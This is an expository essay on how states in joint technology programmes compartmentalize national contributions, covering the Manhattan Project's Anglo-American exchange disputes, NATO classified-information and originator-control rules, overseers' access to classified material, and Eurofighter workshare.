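# Need-to-know compartmentalization of national contributions in multinational technology programs

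## Why partners in a joint programme hide technology from each other

Need-to-know compartmentalization in a multinational technology programme means dividing a shared project so that each state's people see only the parts their own work requires. States use it when they want to build something together, such as a weapon, a fighter aircraft or a fusion reactor, without sharing everything they know. A state usually shields a national component, which is a part of the joint system that it alone supplies and whose inner workings it may wish to hide from the others. Much of the material is classified, meaning that a government has restricted it because it expects disclosure to cause harm. A clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared person may see information only if their task requires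 it, whatever their rank or level of clearance.

The atomic bomb project of the Second World War is an early and well-recorded case, and the partners in it were close allies.

### The quarrel over exchange, 1941–1943

Britain was initially ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. By July 1941 a British government committee, codenamed MAUD, had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and in October President Roosevelt proposed to Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill did not pursue the offer. According to Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, he sent a cool holding reply two months later. Villa, in *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*, compared the two leaders' files and found no direct reply. Villa adds that the Americans had offered to pay for the research and development. The American project grew quickly after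 Pearl Harbor, and when Churchill asked in June 1942 to pool everything on equal terms, Britain had little left to trade.

In December 1942 the committee in charge of the American atomic project, chaired by Roosevelt's science adviser Vannevar Bush, set out how much to share with the British in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (National Security Archive, 1942). The committee reasoned that the only purpose of exchanging military secrets between allies is to win the war they are fighting together. Britain had told the Americans that it would build no production plants during the war, so plant designs could not help it win. The committee considered stopping all exchange or sharing everything, but preferred to pass on information "only to the extent that it can be used now by the recipient".

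James Conant, Bush's deputy on the committee, had warned in a letter that it would be hard to share research freely while restricting development, since the line between them was unclear and the same people often did both. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces the letter.

The British took the new policy badly. The U.S. State Department's *List of papers* includes messages from Churchill to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, on 16 February 1943, twice on 27 February and again on 20 March. Churchill complained that the American War Department wanted to hear about British experiments but would say nothing about its own. *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2007) quotes Bush's defence that information should go to people who needed it and could use it now for the war effort, not to those who wanted it out of general interest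 or for use after the war. This limited need-to-know to wartime use, which hurt the British because they had no plant to build in 1943 but fully intended to build one later.

Churchill got the policy changed at the top. In Villa's account he paid with agreement to the American timetable for the Normandy landings and with part of Britain's commercial rights. Roosevelt and he signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. It set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, and laid down different exchange rules for different people:

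- Committee members and their immediate technical advisers would exchange everything, on all sections of the project.
- Scientists would have full exchange on research and development with counterparts "engaged in the same sections of the field".
- For the design, construction and operation of large plants, exchange would follow ad hoc arrangements, subject to the committee's approval.

Leslie Groves, the American general in command, made good use of the plant clause. Robert Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's document, describes the clause as just the kind of language Groves needed to withhold things.

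### Where British scientists could go

The December 1942 plan and the access that Britain eventually got differ in an instructive way.

| Work | American plan, December 1942 | British access after Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation of uranium (Berkeley) | No exchange, because Britain did no work on it | About 35 scientists, fully integrated, most until the end of the war |
| Gaseous diffusion of uranium | Unrestricted exchange between the firms building the plant and their British counterparts | Some scientists joined; all had left by autumn 1944 |
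| Plutonium production (Hanford) | Scientific research only, no plant designs | Almost none; James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, visited once |
| Bomb design (Los Alamos) | No exchange | 19 scientists, but none in the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy |

The figures for Berkeley, diffusion and Los Alamos come from Fakley's *The British Mission*, which drew on the British official history; the Hanford entry comes from Wellerstein. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) states that Britain sent scientists to every facility of the project, which is hard to reconcile with the Hanford entry. The site-by-site accounts deserve more weight. Canada received less information than Britain. It hosted laboratories at Montreal and Chalk River, but Groves kept its scientists largely cut off from American information.

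The Americans gave British scientists access only to the information their work required. In 1942 they refused to tell Britain anything about electromagnetic separation, arguing that no British scientist worked on it. Once Mark Oliphant and his colleagues joined the Berkeley team, they needed to know about it. The Americans also kept the British out of Hanford, because they had no work there. Inside Los Alamos, some information was restricted to particular groups, even though everyone there had been admitted to the site. Information restricted to a named group in this way is called a compartment, and others in the programme may have the same level of clearance without having access to it.

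The restrictions on British access to information about plutonium were not very tight. Six of the British scientists at Los Alamos headed joint groups, and Wellerstein notes that the British mission learned a good deal about plutonium there, even though it was excluded from the plant that made it.

### Motives for shielding

**Military advantage.** Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, stated this motive plainly in 1941, when Britain had technology to hide. He warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, quotes him as adding that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to be completely at that neighbour's mercy. A country can have this motive without being hostile to its partner or doubting its intentions, since the partner may lose what it has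 learned. By 1946 American officials were asking whether to help Britain build plutonium reactors at all, given how exposed the country would be in another war. The exposure in 1950 of Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission at Los Alamos who had passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, ended the prospect of such help for some years.

It is unclear how much advantage the shielding preserved. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. When the two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958, Fakley writes, they found that their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways. As a senior official in the British defence ministry, Fakley had some reason to describe it that way, but the date of the British test is not in dispute.

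**Commercial value.** Plutonium reactors also produce heat, and Bush's committee had recognized by December 1942 that this could become a new source of power. Each government then suspected the other's postwar aims. According to the historian Robin Edmonds, whom Kimball cites, the Americans thought the British wanted to profit cheaply from an enormous American enterprise, and the British thought the Americans wanted an industrial as well as a military monopoly. The treaty reflected this suspicion in its fourth article, where Churchill disclaimed any interest in the industrial and commercial side beyond what the American president might consider fair.

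One machine served both purposes, so a partner who was refused the drawings could not tell which purpose was the reason for the refusal. The same is true of most technology that states develop jointly.

**Bargaining power.** A partner can bargain with a secret only until the other side has it or no longer needs it. In 1940 Churchill was reluctant to trade scientific secrets unless Britain got "something very definite in return", as Lee records, although he then allowed one very generous disclosure, the mission that Henry Tizard led to Washington that autumn. By mid-1942 John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, was warning that British knowledge was losing its value fast and that Britain must capitalise on it before the Americans pulled ahead. The warning came too late, and Britain, which had held out for better terms while it was ahead, ended up accepting American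 ones.

Villa describes a further obstacle, deciding who discloses first. Bush wanted the British to hand over everything they had and let the Americans judge its worth afterwards. British officials refused, in part because they had persuaded the Free French to surrender scientific assets on exactly those terms and knew how loosely a "fair return" could be interpreted. Selling knowledge generally poses this problem, because the buyer cannot value it without seeing it and has less reason to pay after seeing it.

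Materials kept their bargaining value better than ideas did. During the war, Canada's uranium gave it less leverage than many historians have supposed; Villa calculates that losing it would have reduced the American supply by 10 to 15 per cent at most. After the war, ore did influence American decisions. Arneson relates in a State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, that an equal split of new ore from July 1946 left Britain with more uranium than it could use and the United States short. Washington reopened negotiations in November 1947. Under the arrangement of January 1948, it obtained most of the available ore, and Britain obtained information exchange in nine agreed areas.

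Sometimes a state hides a component because it is legally obliged to. In the Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States each promised not to tell third parties about their atomic work without the other's consent. Under this third-party rule, a state may not pass on information it received from another state without that state's agreement. The rule is part of originator control, the wider rule that whoever created or introduced information decides how others may use and share it. If Britain had started a joint reactor project with another ally in 1944, it would have needed American permission to explain any part that relied on American work, even if it wanted to be open.

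A state's own laws can also lead it to withhold technology from its partners. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, created a category of "restricted data" that covered civilian as well as military information. Brown notes that the penalties for communicating such data included death. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, after it had passed the Act. Arneson names the Act as the factor inhibiting American exchange with Britain.

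That was true but incomplete. Truman had already refused Prime Minister Attlee the designs of plutonium plants before the Act existed, arguing that "full and effective cooperation" had only ever meant basic science. Lee reports that some recent scholars argue the United States sought a monopoly from the moment the bomb looked credible, so the Act marked less of a break than people used to think. A law can constrain officials and also suit the government that wrote it, and a partner has trouble telling how much of a refusal is due to the law. A promise to a third state is harder to dismiss as an excuse, since the state that made it cannot release itself.

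### From people to components

Britain contributed mainly scientists to the American project, and it was difficult for them to work there without sharing what they knew. Later joint programmes have relied more on hardware. An in-kind contribution consists of finished components, services or staff that a member provides instead of money. Workshare is the division of design and production work among the partner states, usually in proportion to what each buys or pays. Both arrangements make one country responsible for whole parts of a system. That country can then choose black-box supply, which means delivering a component that the recipient may use but not open, copy or study. The British physicists at Los Alamos were in a roughly similar position, because they worked on a bomb that used plutonium from Hanford but could not see how the plant made it. They also learned from using the plutonium,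 as recipients of sealed equipment tend to learn from using the equipment.

The idea now extends to software. In a joint AI lab, which so far exists only in proposals, several states would develop advanced AI models together. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, over a very large number of examples or trials, until it performs well. The resulting numbers are called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

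### The contributing state, its partners and the safety authority

Three parties have a stake in a shielded component. The contributing state wants credit for it and wants to keep its workings secret. The partners depend on it and want to understand it, and some also want to be able to build it. The safety authority, a body inside or above the joint project, must judge whether the whole system is safe to build or run. It cannot do that properly if part of the system is hidden from it, and this kind of secrecy has put people in danger, as at the Oak Ridge uranium plant during the Manhattan Project.

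Telling the authority should do the contributing state much less harm than telling the partners, because the authority has no factory or army that could use the information. It needs an answer to a limited question, such as how a component fails and how the failure affects everything around it, and that rarely requires the manufacturing know-how a competitor would want. A few named people can receive the information under a duty not to pass it on. The Quebec Agreement already had a similar arrangement, which entitled the Combined Policy Committee and its advisers, but not the project's scientists, to know about every section of the project.

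But the committee also shows why a state might not believe in the separation. Its members remained ministers, officials and advisers of the partner governments while they sat in Washington. As senior technical adviser to the British members, Chadwick was entitled to information on every section, and he also headed the British mission. Nobody could have expected him to forget what he knew when Britain planned its own programme. The scientists under him went home to senior posts, and Fakley credits the wartime collaboration with changing the course of British nuclear work. An authority staffed by nationals on loan from the member states for a few years would have the same difficulty, even if they all behaved impeccably.

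Some officials with access to a partner's technology will not keep it secret. Donald Maclean was in charge of atomic energy affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, and he told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain would build atomic weapons. He defected to the Soviet Union in 1951. A state that had trusted only the committee with its information would still have been exposed, and tightening the rules later could not have recovered what was lost.

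Safety reviews can also reveal technology that a partner wants to hide. If the safety authority orders thicker shielding around a sealed reactor, for example, every partner's engineers can work out something about what is inside. But if it keeps its findings to itself, the partners have only its word that the component is safe.

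## NATO's rules on classified information, and whether they bind overseers

NATO's member states have had common rules for protecting each other's secrets since 1950. The rules apply to papers circulated in the alliance's committees and to drawings and hardware in joint weapons projects. The European Union modelled its own security regulations on them in 2001. Until 2002 the main policy document was C-M(55)15(Final). Its successor is C-M(2002)49, which NATO reissued in November 2020 as C-M(2002)49-REV1.

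Suppose that six NATO states are building an underwater drone together and that Norway supplies the battery. A Norwegian national laboratory has written a report on the conditions under which the battery overheats and catches fire. The report contains discharge curves from which a specialist could work out how far and how fast the drone can travel, so Norway would like to keep it from most of the people on the project. But the people who must decide whether the drone is safe to store aboard a ship need to read it.

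### The path of one report

The laboratory has to mark the report before it enters the project. NATO's four classification levels, from lowest to highest, are NATO RESTRICTED, NATO CONFIDENTIAL, NATO SECRET and COSMIC TOP SECRET. Norway, as the originator, chooses the level based on how much harm disclosure would do to the alliance. If it picks NATO SECRET, nobody else may lower the level without Norway's consent, even if every other partner thinks the report is harmless.

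NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, in an edition with amendments that the alliance's Council approved in November 1974, defines the word "NATO" on a document's cover as a sign that the document is NATO's property. A few pages earlier, the same edition says that contributed information remains the property of its originator. Presumably the alliance owned the physical document and the contributing state owned the information in it, though the drafters did not explain.

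An Italian engineer on the project now asks to read the report. Each NATO state clears its own nationals, so Italy decides whether the engineer is trustworthy enough, and Norway has to rely on that decision. In the 1970s the standard was "unquestioned loyalty", together with character, habits and associates that left no doubt about the person. If Italy learned something damaging about an Italian serving in a NATO agency, it could either tell the agency's security staff, as far as its own national security allowed, or withdraw the clearance. It could therefore keep its allies from learning why the person had become a risk to them.

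The 2020 policy requires a positive finding that the engineer needs the report for an official task, as well as a clearance if the report is classified NATO CONFIDENTIAL or above. In the 1970s, NATO let officials of the government department or NATO body where a person worked authorize that person's access. Under that rule, Italian officials or project staff would judge the Italian engineer's need for Norwegian information. Need-to-know alone therefore leaves the recipient's side considerable discretion, which is one reason contributing states also want originator control.

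The US Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II* also makes each American who holds NATO classified information responsible for checking that a colleague is authorized before sharing it, in conversation or on paper. Need-to-know applies even to RESTRICTED information, the lowest level, which requires no clearance. The UK Government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) forbids British contractors to discuss such material with anyone who lacks a need to know, and limits sharing to what the organisation needs to conduct its business efficiently.

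The report travels through a registry, an office that records the arrival, location, copying and destruction of the more sensitive documents. Under the older rules, a SECRET document went out in two opaque covers, and only the inner one carried the classification. The receipt inside showed the reference number, copy number, date and language, but not the title, so that the receipt could remain unclassified. For COSMIC TOP SECRET, the registry kept a list of named people, who signed a certificate when they joined the list and another when they left it. Registry records let an investigator find out later who had a document. They don't stop a reader from misusing it, but people who know they can be traced tend to be more careful.

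Norway can also put a dissemination limitation on the report, an extra marking that might confine it to the six participating states or to the working group on batteries. The 2020 policy counters this power with a "responsibility to share", under which a holder who keeps information from a colleague who needs it has failed in a duty, just as a careless holder has. This responsibility is much weaker than the power to restrict. NATO has elaborate procedures for refusing and recording access, but nothing comparable for a partner who thinks that another state is withholding information. The responsibility also starts only once information has reached the alliance, so Norway could decide never to contribute the fire report without breaching any NATO rule on classified information.

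Finally, the project might want a Swiss laboratory to repeat the fire tests. Switzerland is outside NATO, so the third-party rule applies and Norway must consent. NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organisation* (2015), an amendment that replaced the policy's enclosure on industry, treats signing such a contract as a release of information in itself. Switzerland must also have a security agreement with either NATO or the member state sponsoring the contract, and an authority with the power to make the laboratory protect the information it receives.

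### Originator control before and after 2002

NATO's older policy allowed information contributed by a member state to circulate inside the alliance, on a need-to-know basis, "without reference to the originator". The originator's consent was needed only for release outside NATO. Under that rule, a NATO committee on submarine power supplies could have received Norway's fire report from the drone project, and a Greek or Turkish member could have read it, without anyone asking Norway. The current policy makes originator control an express principle, and the originator can set limits that apply even between allies.

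The rest of the older text gave originators and contributing governments some control over distribution, so it does not support the impression from the two passages that the allies once pooled their secrets and later stopped. For anything CONFIDENTIAL or above, the originator was supposed to specify the first distribution, and the addressee could then widen it according to need. If a committee thought one of its technical reports should be read more widely within the member governments, under national markings instead of NATO ones, it first had to get the consent of the governments that had contributed to it. A state could also restrict circulation by classifying a paper COSMIC TOP SECRET, because anyone who wanted an extra copy then normally had to ask the originator.

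Alasdair Roberts, a scholar of public administration who studied the 1964 edition, concluded that originator control already overrode need-to-know. An originator could choose a classification level so high that few people qualified to read the document, and no other government could lower it. Roberts's reading implies that a determined state had most of the control it wanted well before the policy was rewritten.

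The restrictions on industrial projects are another reason for caution. Under the 2015 enclosure, releasing information to a firm in a NATO country that has not joined the project requires the consent of the project office, the originator or both, depending on the case. Denmark, for example, is an ally but has not joined the drone project, so releasing project information to a Danish firm would require such consent. This may not be as sharp a break with free circulation inside the alliance as it looks, because the old policy had its own industrial enclosure, and joint projects may well have kept non-participants out under that.

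The practical change was probably smaller than the change in wording. In 1974 a state could control a document's first readers and its classification, but after that it had to trust the addressees. Today it can openly limit later readers as well, without exaggerating how sensitive the document is. Where it sets no limit, the holders still have to judge who needs the information. Neither text shows how often originators objected to a transfer or how often addressees simply forwarded the file, so measuring the practical change would require evidence of how registries and project offices usually handled documents.

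### National compartments inside the alliance

Some information shared with NATO carries conditions that ordinary NATO clearance does not satisfy. One example is ATOMAL, the marking for atomic information that the United States or Britain has released to the alliance under a 1964 agreement. The US Department of Defense requires a separate access briefing for each level and type of NATO information, and treats ATOMAL as its own type. Much of the American information is "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act, the law that hampered exchange with Britain after 1946. Congress kept control of this data when it allowed officials to share it with NATO. ATOMAL information has its own handling rules, which apply in every allied ministry that holds a copy.

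US-SIOP works in a similar way. SIOP stands for Single Integrated Operational Plan, which was long the name of the United States' plan for nuclear war. Allies whose aircraft or bases had a part in the plan had to know something about it, but Washington did not want the rest of NATO to see that information. Signals intelligence, meaning information from intercepted communications, is another category with its own policy and marking. Anyone who learns what an intelligence service has intercepted can often guess how, and a target who hears of it will change codes or stop talking.

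These categories are compartments in the same sense as the groups at Los Alamos. Even a Norwegian admiral with the highest NATO clearance may not open an ATOMAL file without specific authorization. The categories are also national, because their conditions come mainly from the state that supplied the information or from the few states that collect it.

A national compartment lets the contributing state share information with a few people rather than with everyone or no one. The United States could have kept its nuclear information out of NATO altogether, but it released some to a short list of allied officials who needed it for planning. If Norway could put the battery report in a compartment open to, say, four safety reviewers, it would have less reason to leave the report in a safe in Oslo. However, people outside a compartment may not know that it exists, so they cannot ask for information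 in it that bears on their own work.

### Security instructions for a single project

General policy cannot specify which facts about a particular battery are secret, so for major programmes NATO does this in a Project Security Instruction, which is annexed to the contract. Under Enclosure G (2015), the instruction supplements the general rules, sets procedures for the project and assigns responsibility for carrying them out. Smaller contracts have a shorter version, the security aspects letter. NATO's *Directive on Classified Project and Industrial Security* (2015) contains the detailed requirements and binds member states as well as the alliance's own commands and agencies. The four-nation Eurofighter combat aircraft programme also uses project security instructions.

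For a national component, the most important part of the instruction is the classification guide, which assigns a level to each element of the project. For the drone, it might leave the battery's dimensions and connectors unclassified, rate its operating temperatures RESTRICTED and make its discharge curves SECRET. Whoever drafts the guide in effect decides how much the other partners' engineers will see. Contractors have to classify subcontracted work by the same guide, so a cautious early entry will also affect firms that had no part in the drafting.

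The rules cover hardware as well as documents. A contractor must protect classified information that is "embodied in articles manufactured by the Contractor", as NATO puts it, and can lose the contract for failing to do so. In black-box supply, this means that if the electrode design is secret, the finished battery contains a secret. A partner's technician who opens the casing then gains access to classified information, just as if they had read the drawings.

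Enclosure G also requires a company to have a facility security clearance before it can hold or produce information at CONFIDENTIAL or above, and the company's own government must be satisfied that its premises and procedures are adequate. Bidders without that clearance may still compete, so the contracting authority should keep the classification of the tender papers as low as it can while still allowing a competent bid. This is one of the few provisions in the enclosure that favour wider disclosure, because firms need to understand a job in order to price it.

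Visits across borders follow a similar pattern. If the visitor will see anything CONFIDENTIAL or above, or walk unescorted through a secure area, the national security authority must approve the visit. For RESTRICTED material, the two sites can arrange the visit themselves. An engineer on loan from one partner's factory to another's needs a clearance certificate, which one government sends to the other.

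Enclosure G does not provide for safety reviewers. Someone examining the battery's fire protection falls under the rules for ordinary visitors, ordinary project members or outsiders. The partners are free to improve on this by writing into the Project Security Instruction that named reviewers have a need to know everything about how each component fails. They could also list the failure data separately in the classification guide, so that reviewers need not receive the manufacturing data with it. This is best settled before the contract is signed, while Norway still wants its battery chosen. ITER, the international fusion project, put its own confidentiality rules into its founding documents.

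### What NATO's security inspectors look for

NATO has an inspectorate above its member states. It set up a Security Bureau in its early years and in 1955 put it in charge of coordinating security overall. The bureau's successor, the NATO Office of Security, advises national authorities, inspects their arrangements from time to time and receives their reports of possible breaches. Because the office can enter a national ministry and find fault with what it sees, an outsider could see it as the beginnings of a safety authority.

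A security inspection examines how classified information is protected. An inspector in Oslo would check whether the fire report was in an approved safe, whether the copy numbers matched the register, and whether everyone who had signed for it held a valid clearance. The inspector might have the report in hand, but asking whether the battery's vent is large enough would be outside the task, and under need-to-know the inspector would have no claim to the pages needed to answer that question. National security authorities face the same limits when they inspect a contractor, so a component can still be a fire hazard after every inspection has been passed.

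The older policy went much further on computer security. By 1974 the allies were worried about computers, which held large amounts of classified material in a small space and made need-to-know harder to enforce than it was with locked cabinets. NATO therefore required an evaluation of the security features of hardware and software. Before a NATO body bought a system, the supplier was to describe those features completely and explain how they worked. The purchase specification was also supposed to oblige the supplier to provide, on request, documentation of all the hardware and software as first delivered, to identify later modifications and to state how they affected security.

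An independent, technically qualified team with suitable clearance was to test the system before it handled any secrets. NATO's commands and agencies were then to repeat the test at least once a year, and after any repair, modification or failure that could have affected the safeguards.

A safety authority would want similar powers to see design documents and a record of changes, and to require independent testing and a fresh test after each change. Governments accepted these powers because the computer had become part of the protection for classified information, and nobody could judge that protection without examining how it worked. The precedent is limited because the supplier was selling to NATO and could lose the sale by refusing. A member state that contributes a component in kind is harder to turn away, particularly if nobody else in the project can make one.

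### Whether an overseer is a third party

Suppose the drone project does have a safety authority, and Italy is willing to show the authority its copy of the Norwegian report. Norway objects, arguing that it gave the report to its partners and that the authority is a third party. NATO's security agreement forbids disclosure to non-NATO parties without the originator's consent. This rule plainly covers the Swiss laboratory, but it is less clear whether it covers a body the partners created to supervise their own project.

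The question has come up most often in intelligence, where services exchange material under the third-party rule while parliaments and courts try to supervise the services that receive it. If a foreign service can treat the supervisor as a third party, it can put part of another country's government beyond the reach of that country's law.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed overseers' access to classified information in its judgment of 19 May 2020 (1 BvR 2835/17). Journalists working abroad and the organization Reporters Without Borders had challenged the law under which the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) intercepted communications between foreigners in other countries. The court ruled that the German constitution's protection of private communications extends to foreigners abroad, and that the law was unconstitutional, in part because it lacked proper oversight. It called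 for continuous, independent legal control of the interception, including cooperation with foreign services, by people with full access to what the BND was doing.

The third-party rule prevented overseers from having full access. The court accepted that the BND depends on its partners and that they expect confidentiality, but not that the rule could therefore keep the overseers out. It saw the rule as a practice based on understandings between services, which those services can change. The German government had to design the oversight bodies and its arrangements with foreign partners so that the overseers would no longer count as third parties. The design included strict secrecy on the overseers' part.

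That last condition helps to explain a decision from October 2016, in which the same court seemed to reach the opposite result. A parliamentary committee of inquiry wanted the list of search terms that the American National Security Agency had given to the BND, and the court allowed the government to withhold it. The committee's members were politicians, and part of their inquiry was public. An originator has more to fear from sharing information with them than with the small, professional body the court had in mind in 2020, which would work behind closed doors.

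Parliament rewrote the law in the spring of 2021. Since January 2022, an Independent Control Council has supervised the BND's foreign interception. The council has a court-like branch of six experienced federal judges and an administrative branch that supports them. It can look at the BND's files and enter its premises.

The judgment is a limited precedent for a joint technical project. It rests on the rights of people under surveillance, and no such right supports a safety authority's request for a battery report. It also binds only Germany. A foreign service that dislikes the new council can share less information, and no German court can prevent it. The court's view that partners can settle by agreement whether an overseer is a third party does carry over to other fields, as does its view that the answer depends a good deal on how the overseer is set up.

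Britain has kept more of the old rule. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the country's intelligence agencies, and its members read highly classified material. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, however, a minister may withhold "sensitive information" from the committee on national security grounds. The definition includes information from a foreign government that does not consent to its disclosure. The minister may still choose to share such information, but the committee's need for it does not remove it from the category.

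### Access for the EU's space accreditors

The European Union's space programme more closely resembles a joint technical project. It runs the Galileo navigation satellites, which rely on ground stations and control centres on the territory of several states and on equipment from many national suppliers. Under Regulation (EU) 2021/696, a Security Accreditation Board must approve the programme's systems as secure enough before a satellite is launched or a system goes into operation.

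Unlike the NATO Office of Security, the board judges the system itself as well as the storage of documents. It must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it needs information from the member states to do so. The regulation requires them to give duly authorized people appointed by the board access to any information, area or site connected with the security of systems under their jurisdiction, including for the audits and tests that the board decides on. A state may not discriminate between appointees from different member states, so France could not admit French auditors and turn away Polish ones.

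The same provision also protects the states. Access requires the agreement of the national security authorities, takes place under their supervision and must comply with national law. A government that wanted to be difficult could argue over the terms of a visit, keep an escort in the room or cite a secrecy statute. States have a separate duty to send the board relevant information, but each state decides what is relevant. The appointees therefore have a right of entry that the host state can narrow, and much depends on whether that state wants the system approved. Usually it will, because the board can withhold its approval and a delayed launch is expensive for everyone.

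The board has a representative from each member state, along with the European Commission and the High Representative, who is in charge of the EU's foreign policy. Its membership resembles that of the wartime Combined Policy Committee more than that of the German council of judges. A contributing state has to accept that an official from a country with a rival space industry may judge its equipment. This is tolerable partly because the appointees who visit a site need not report everything they saw to the full board. The board also assesses security, such as whether an attacker could jam or take over a system, whereas a safety authority would have to consider failures that involve no attacker.

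### The case against originator control and the case for it

Roberts criticized NATO's rules in 2002 and early 2003. By then eleven countries of Central and Eastern Europe had adopted secrecy laws, many of them in a rush to meet the alliance's conditions for joining. He objected that the rules reached too far. They were meant to shape how an entire government handled sensitive information, including material unrelated to NATO, and the lowest classification applied to information whose disclosure would hardly matter. Norway had proposed abolishing that level in 1955, and Denmark had complained in 1957 that the system encouraged overclassification, but neither prevailed over the other members.

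In Roberts's view, originator control made this worse because it spread. Britain's freedom of information law included an exemption for information from other states. Canada allowed its government to cut off appeals against the withholding of allied material. The EU, preparing to cooperate with NATO, gave the alliance a veto over the release of its documents. Citizens of all these countries lost some access to their own governments' files through a policy they could not read, because NATO refused to publish it even though it was unclassified. Roberts borrowed the political theorist Dennis Thompson's test that secrecy may be justified, but the decision to adopt it should be made in public.

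NATO has since allowed publication, and both the 1970s edition and the 2015 enclosure are now stamped as publicly disclosed. Scholars still study the broader question of what the public may learn about the alliance's work. Nolen (2021), in *Secrecy of International Organizations*, uses two case studies, NATO's air strikes in Afghanistan and the abuse of Interpol's wanted-person notices.

Defenders of originator control argue that states would share less without it. Canada's justice minister, Anne McLellan, told parliament in 2001 that allies would not provide information without a guarantee of confidentiality. Ministers have an interest in saying so, and the claim is hard to test, because nobody outside a government can count the documents it decided not to send. But some historical evidence supports it. In the early 1950s British officials disliked the intrusive background checks that the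 United States wanted its allies to adopt. Washington made clear that Britain would not receive information about nuclear weapons without them, and in 1952 London gave in and changed how it vetted its civil servants.

That episode supports the defence only partly. The Americans wanted assurance that British readers were reliable, and were prepared to share more once they had it. They were not asking Britain to exempt anyone from supervision. Most of Roberts's examples concern the public's right to see documents, which is a much larger demand than showing a report to a few cleared reviewers who may not pass it on. A state can reasonably refuse to publish its battery data without having a good reason to withhold them from the people who must decide where the drone may be stored.

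Such a state will still want to know who the reviewers are and what happens to their notes, and it will want to be asked in advance. If the partners ask before they choose a battery, Norway can agree to the reviewers' access or lose the contract to another supplier. Norway has much less to lose by refusing once the drone has been designed around its battery.

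## Workshare and withheld technology in joint fighter programmes

Governments that build a fighter aircraft together create dozens of parts that only one partner can supply, because each government wants its own factories to design and make something valuable. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain have done this since the 1980s with the Eurofighter Typhoon.

### How the Eurofighter partners divide the work

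The four countries follow a rule called *juste retour*, or fair return. Each country's industry gets a share of the production work equal to that country's share of the aircraft on order. In 1998 the partners planned to buy 620 aircraft. Britain wanted 232 of them, or 37.42 per cent, so British firms were due that share of the work by value.

| Country | Aircraft planned, 1998 | Production share | Development share | Aircraft ordered by 2021 | Share on 2021 orders |
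|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 232 | 37.42% | 33% | 160 | 31.3% |
| Germany | 180 | 29.03% | 33% | 181 | 35.4% |
| Italy | 121 | 19.52% | 21% | 96 | 18.8% |
| Spain | 87 | 14.03% | 13% | 74 | 14.5% |

The development shares come from PwC Strategy&'s *Eurofighter industrial and economic assessment* (2024), a study for the Eurofighter consortium. The 2021 orders come from Matthews and Al-Saadi's *Organisational Complexity of the Eurofighter Typhoon Collaborative Supply Chain* (2021). The last column applies the 1998 rule to those orders, which would give Germany the largest share of the work. But the partners did not change the production percentages when they cut their orders in 2009, or when Germany later bought more aircraft.

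They had a practical reason not to reopen the question. Moving production of a part to another country means moving drawings, tooling and people who know how to make it. Before production began, Barrie reported in Flight International that Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) had warned that a large reallocation would be hard to achieve at acceptable cost without some delay.

A country's workshare percentage determines how much of the work it gets. The partners negotiate which parts, partly on competence and partly through political trades. BAE Systems led on avionics, the aircraft's electronics, because it had done so on the earlier Tornado. Countries with experience in a technology therefore tend to get more of the work on it, which gives the others less chance to learn it.

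One of the two organizations that manage the arrangement is the customer, the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency (NETMA). It signs contracts for the four governments, checks that the companies fulfil them and settles disputes over workshare. Senior officers from each country sit on its steering committee, whose decisions must be unanimous. NETMA also keeps a running account of the parts that cross borders and corrects any imbalance with cash or extra work, so that each government pays mainly its own industry.

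The supplier, Eurofighter GmbH, belongs to BAE Systems, Leonardo and the German and Spanish arms of Airbus. It coordinates the aircraft's design, production and upgrades. A separate consortium, Eurojet, does the same for the engine. Matthews and Al-Saadi found that both NETMA and Eurofighter GmbH had too little authority of their own, and that divisions between the organizations involved limited the flow of information.

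### How the knowledge follows the work

The partners divide design work mainly at two levels, making a company responsible for either a whole system, such as communications, or one piece of equipment within it, such as a radio. Matthews and Al-Saadi count 42 systems, but the assignments they list total 41: 21 to BAE, ten to Leonardo, seven to Airbus in Germany and three to Airbus in Spain. The systems contain nearly 800 items of equipment. The companies regard the systems as the most valuable work and keep as much of it in-house as they can.

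The company responsible for a system or item is in effect its design authority, the organization that holds the design data and may approve changes. Its partners receive the interface data they need to connect their own parts. For example, Germany makes the centre fuselage, and Leonardo makes the left wing in Italy. The German engineers need to know where the wing attaches, what loads it passes on, and where the fuel pipes and cables cross, but they don't need to know how Leonardo makes the wing or how close it comes to breaking under a given load.

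Interface data are enough for assembly, but often not for finding a fault. Marconi, a British electronics company, tested some equipment that firms in other partner countries had built. When a component failed, Marconi had to send it back to its manufacturer for repair and then test it again. Matthews and Al-Saadi give this as an example of the inefficiency of workshare.

Airbus in Spain is responsible for the communications system, which includes a NATO data link controlled by the United States, a country outside the partnership. Airbus can design the system around the link, but neither the company nor the Spanish government can decide who may use the link, because the US government decides which air forces receive the cryptographic keys.

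The partners recognized that dividing the work also divided the information. They set up five joint teams, for avionics, flight control, utility control, structure and weapons integration, partly to reduce that separation. Eurofighter GmbH gave the teams weak backing, and their host countries had too much influence over them, so progress was limited.

### Radars and defensive aids

Partners can end up with separate equipment for reasons other than protecting secrets. Secrecy did not cause Eurofighter's longest dispute, which was over its first radar. Ritchie (2025) traced that dispute through the British records in *Eurofighter Typhoon*, an official Royal Air Force history.

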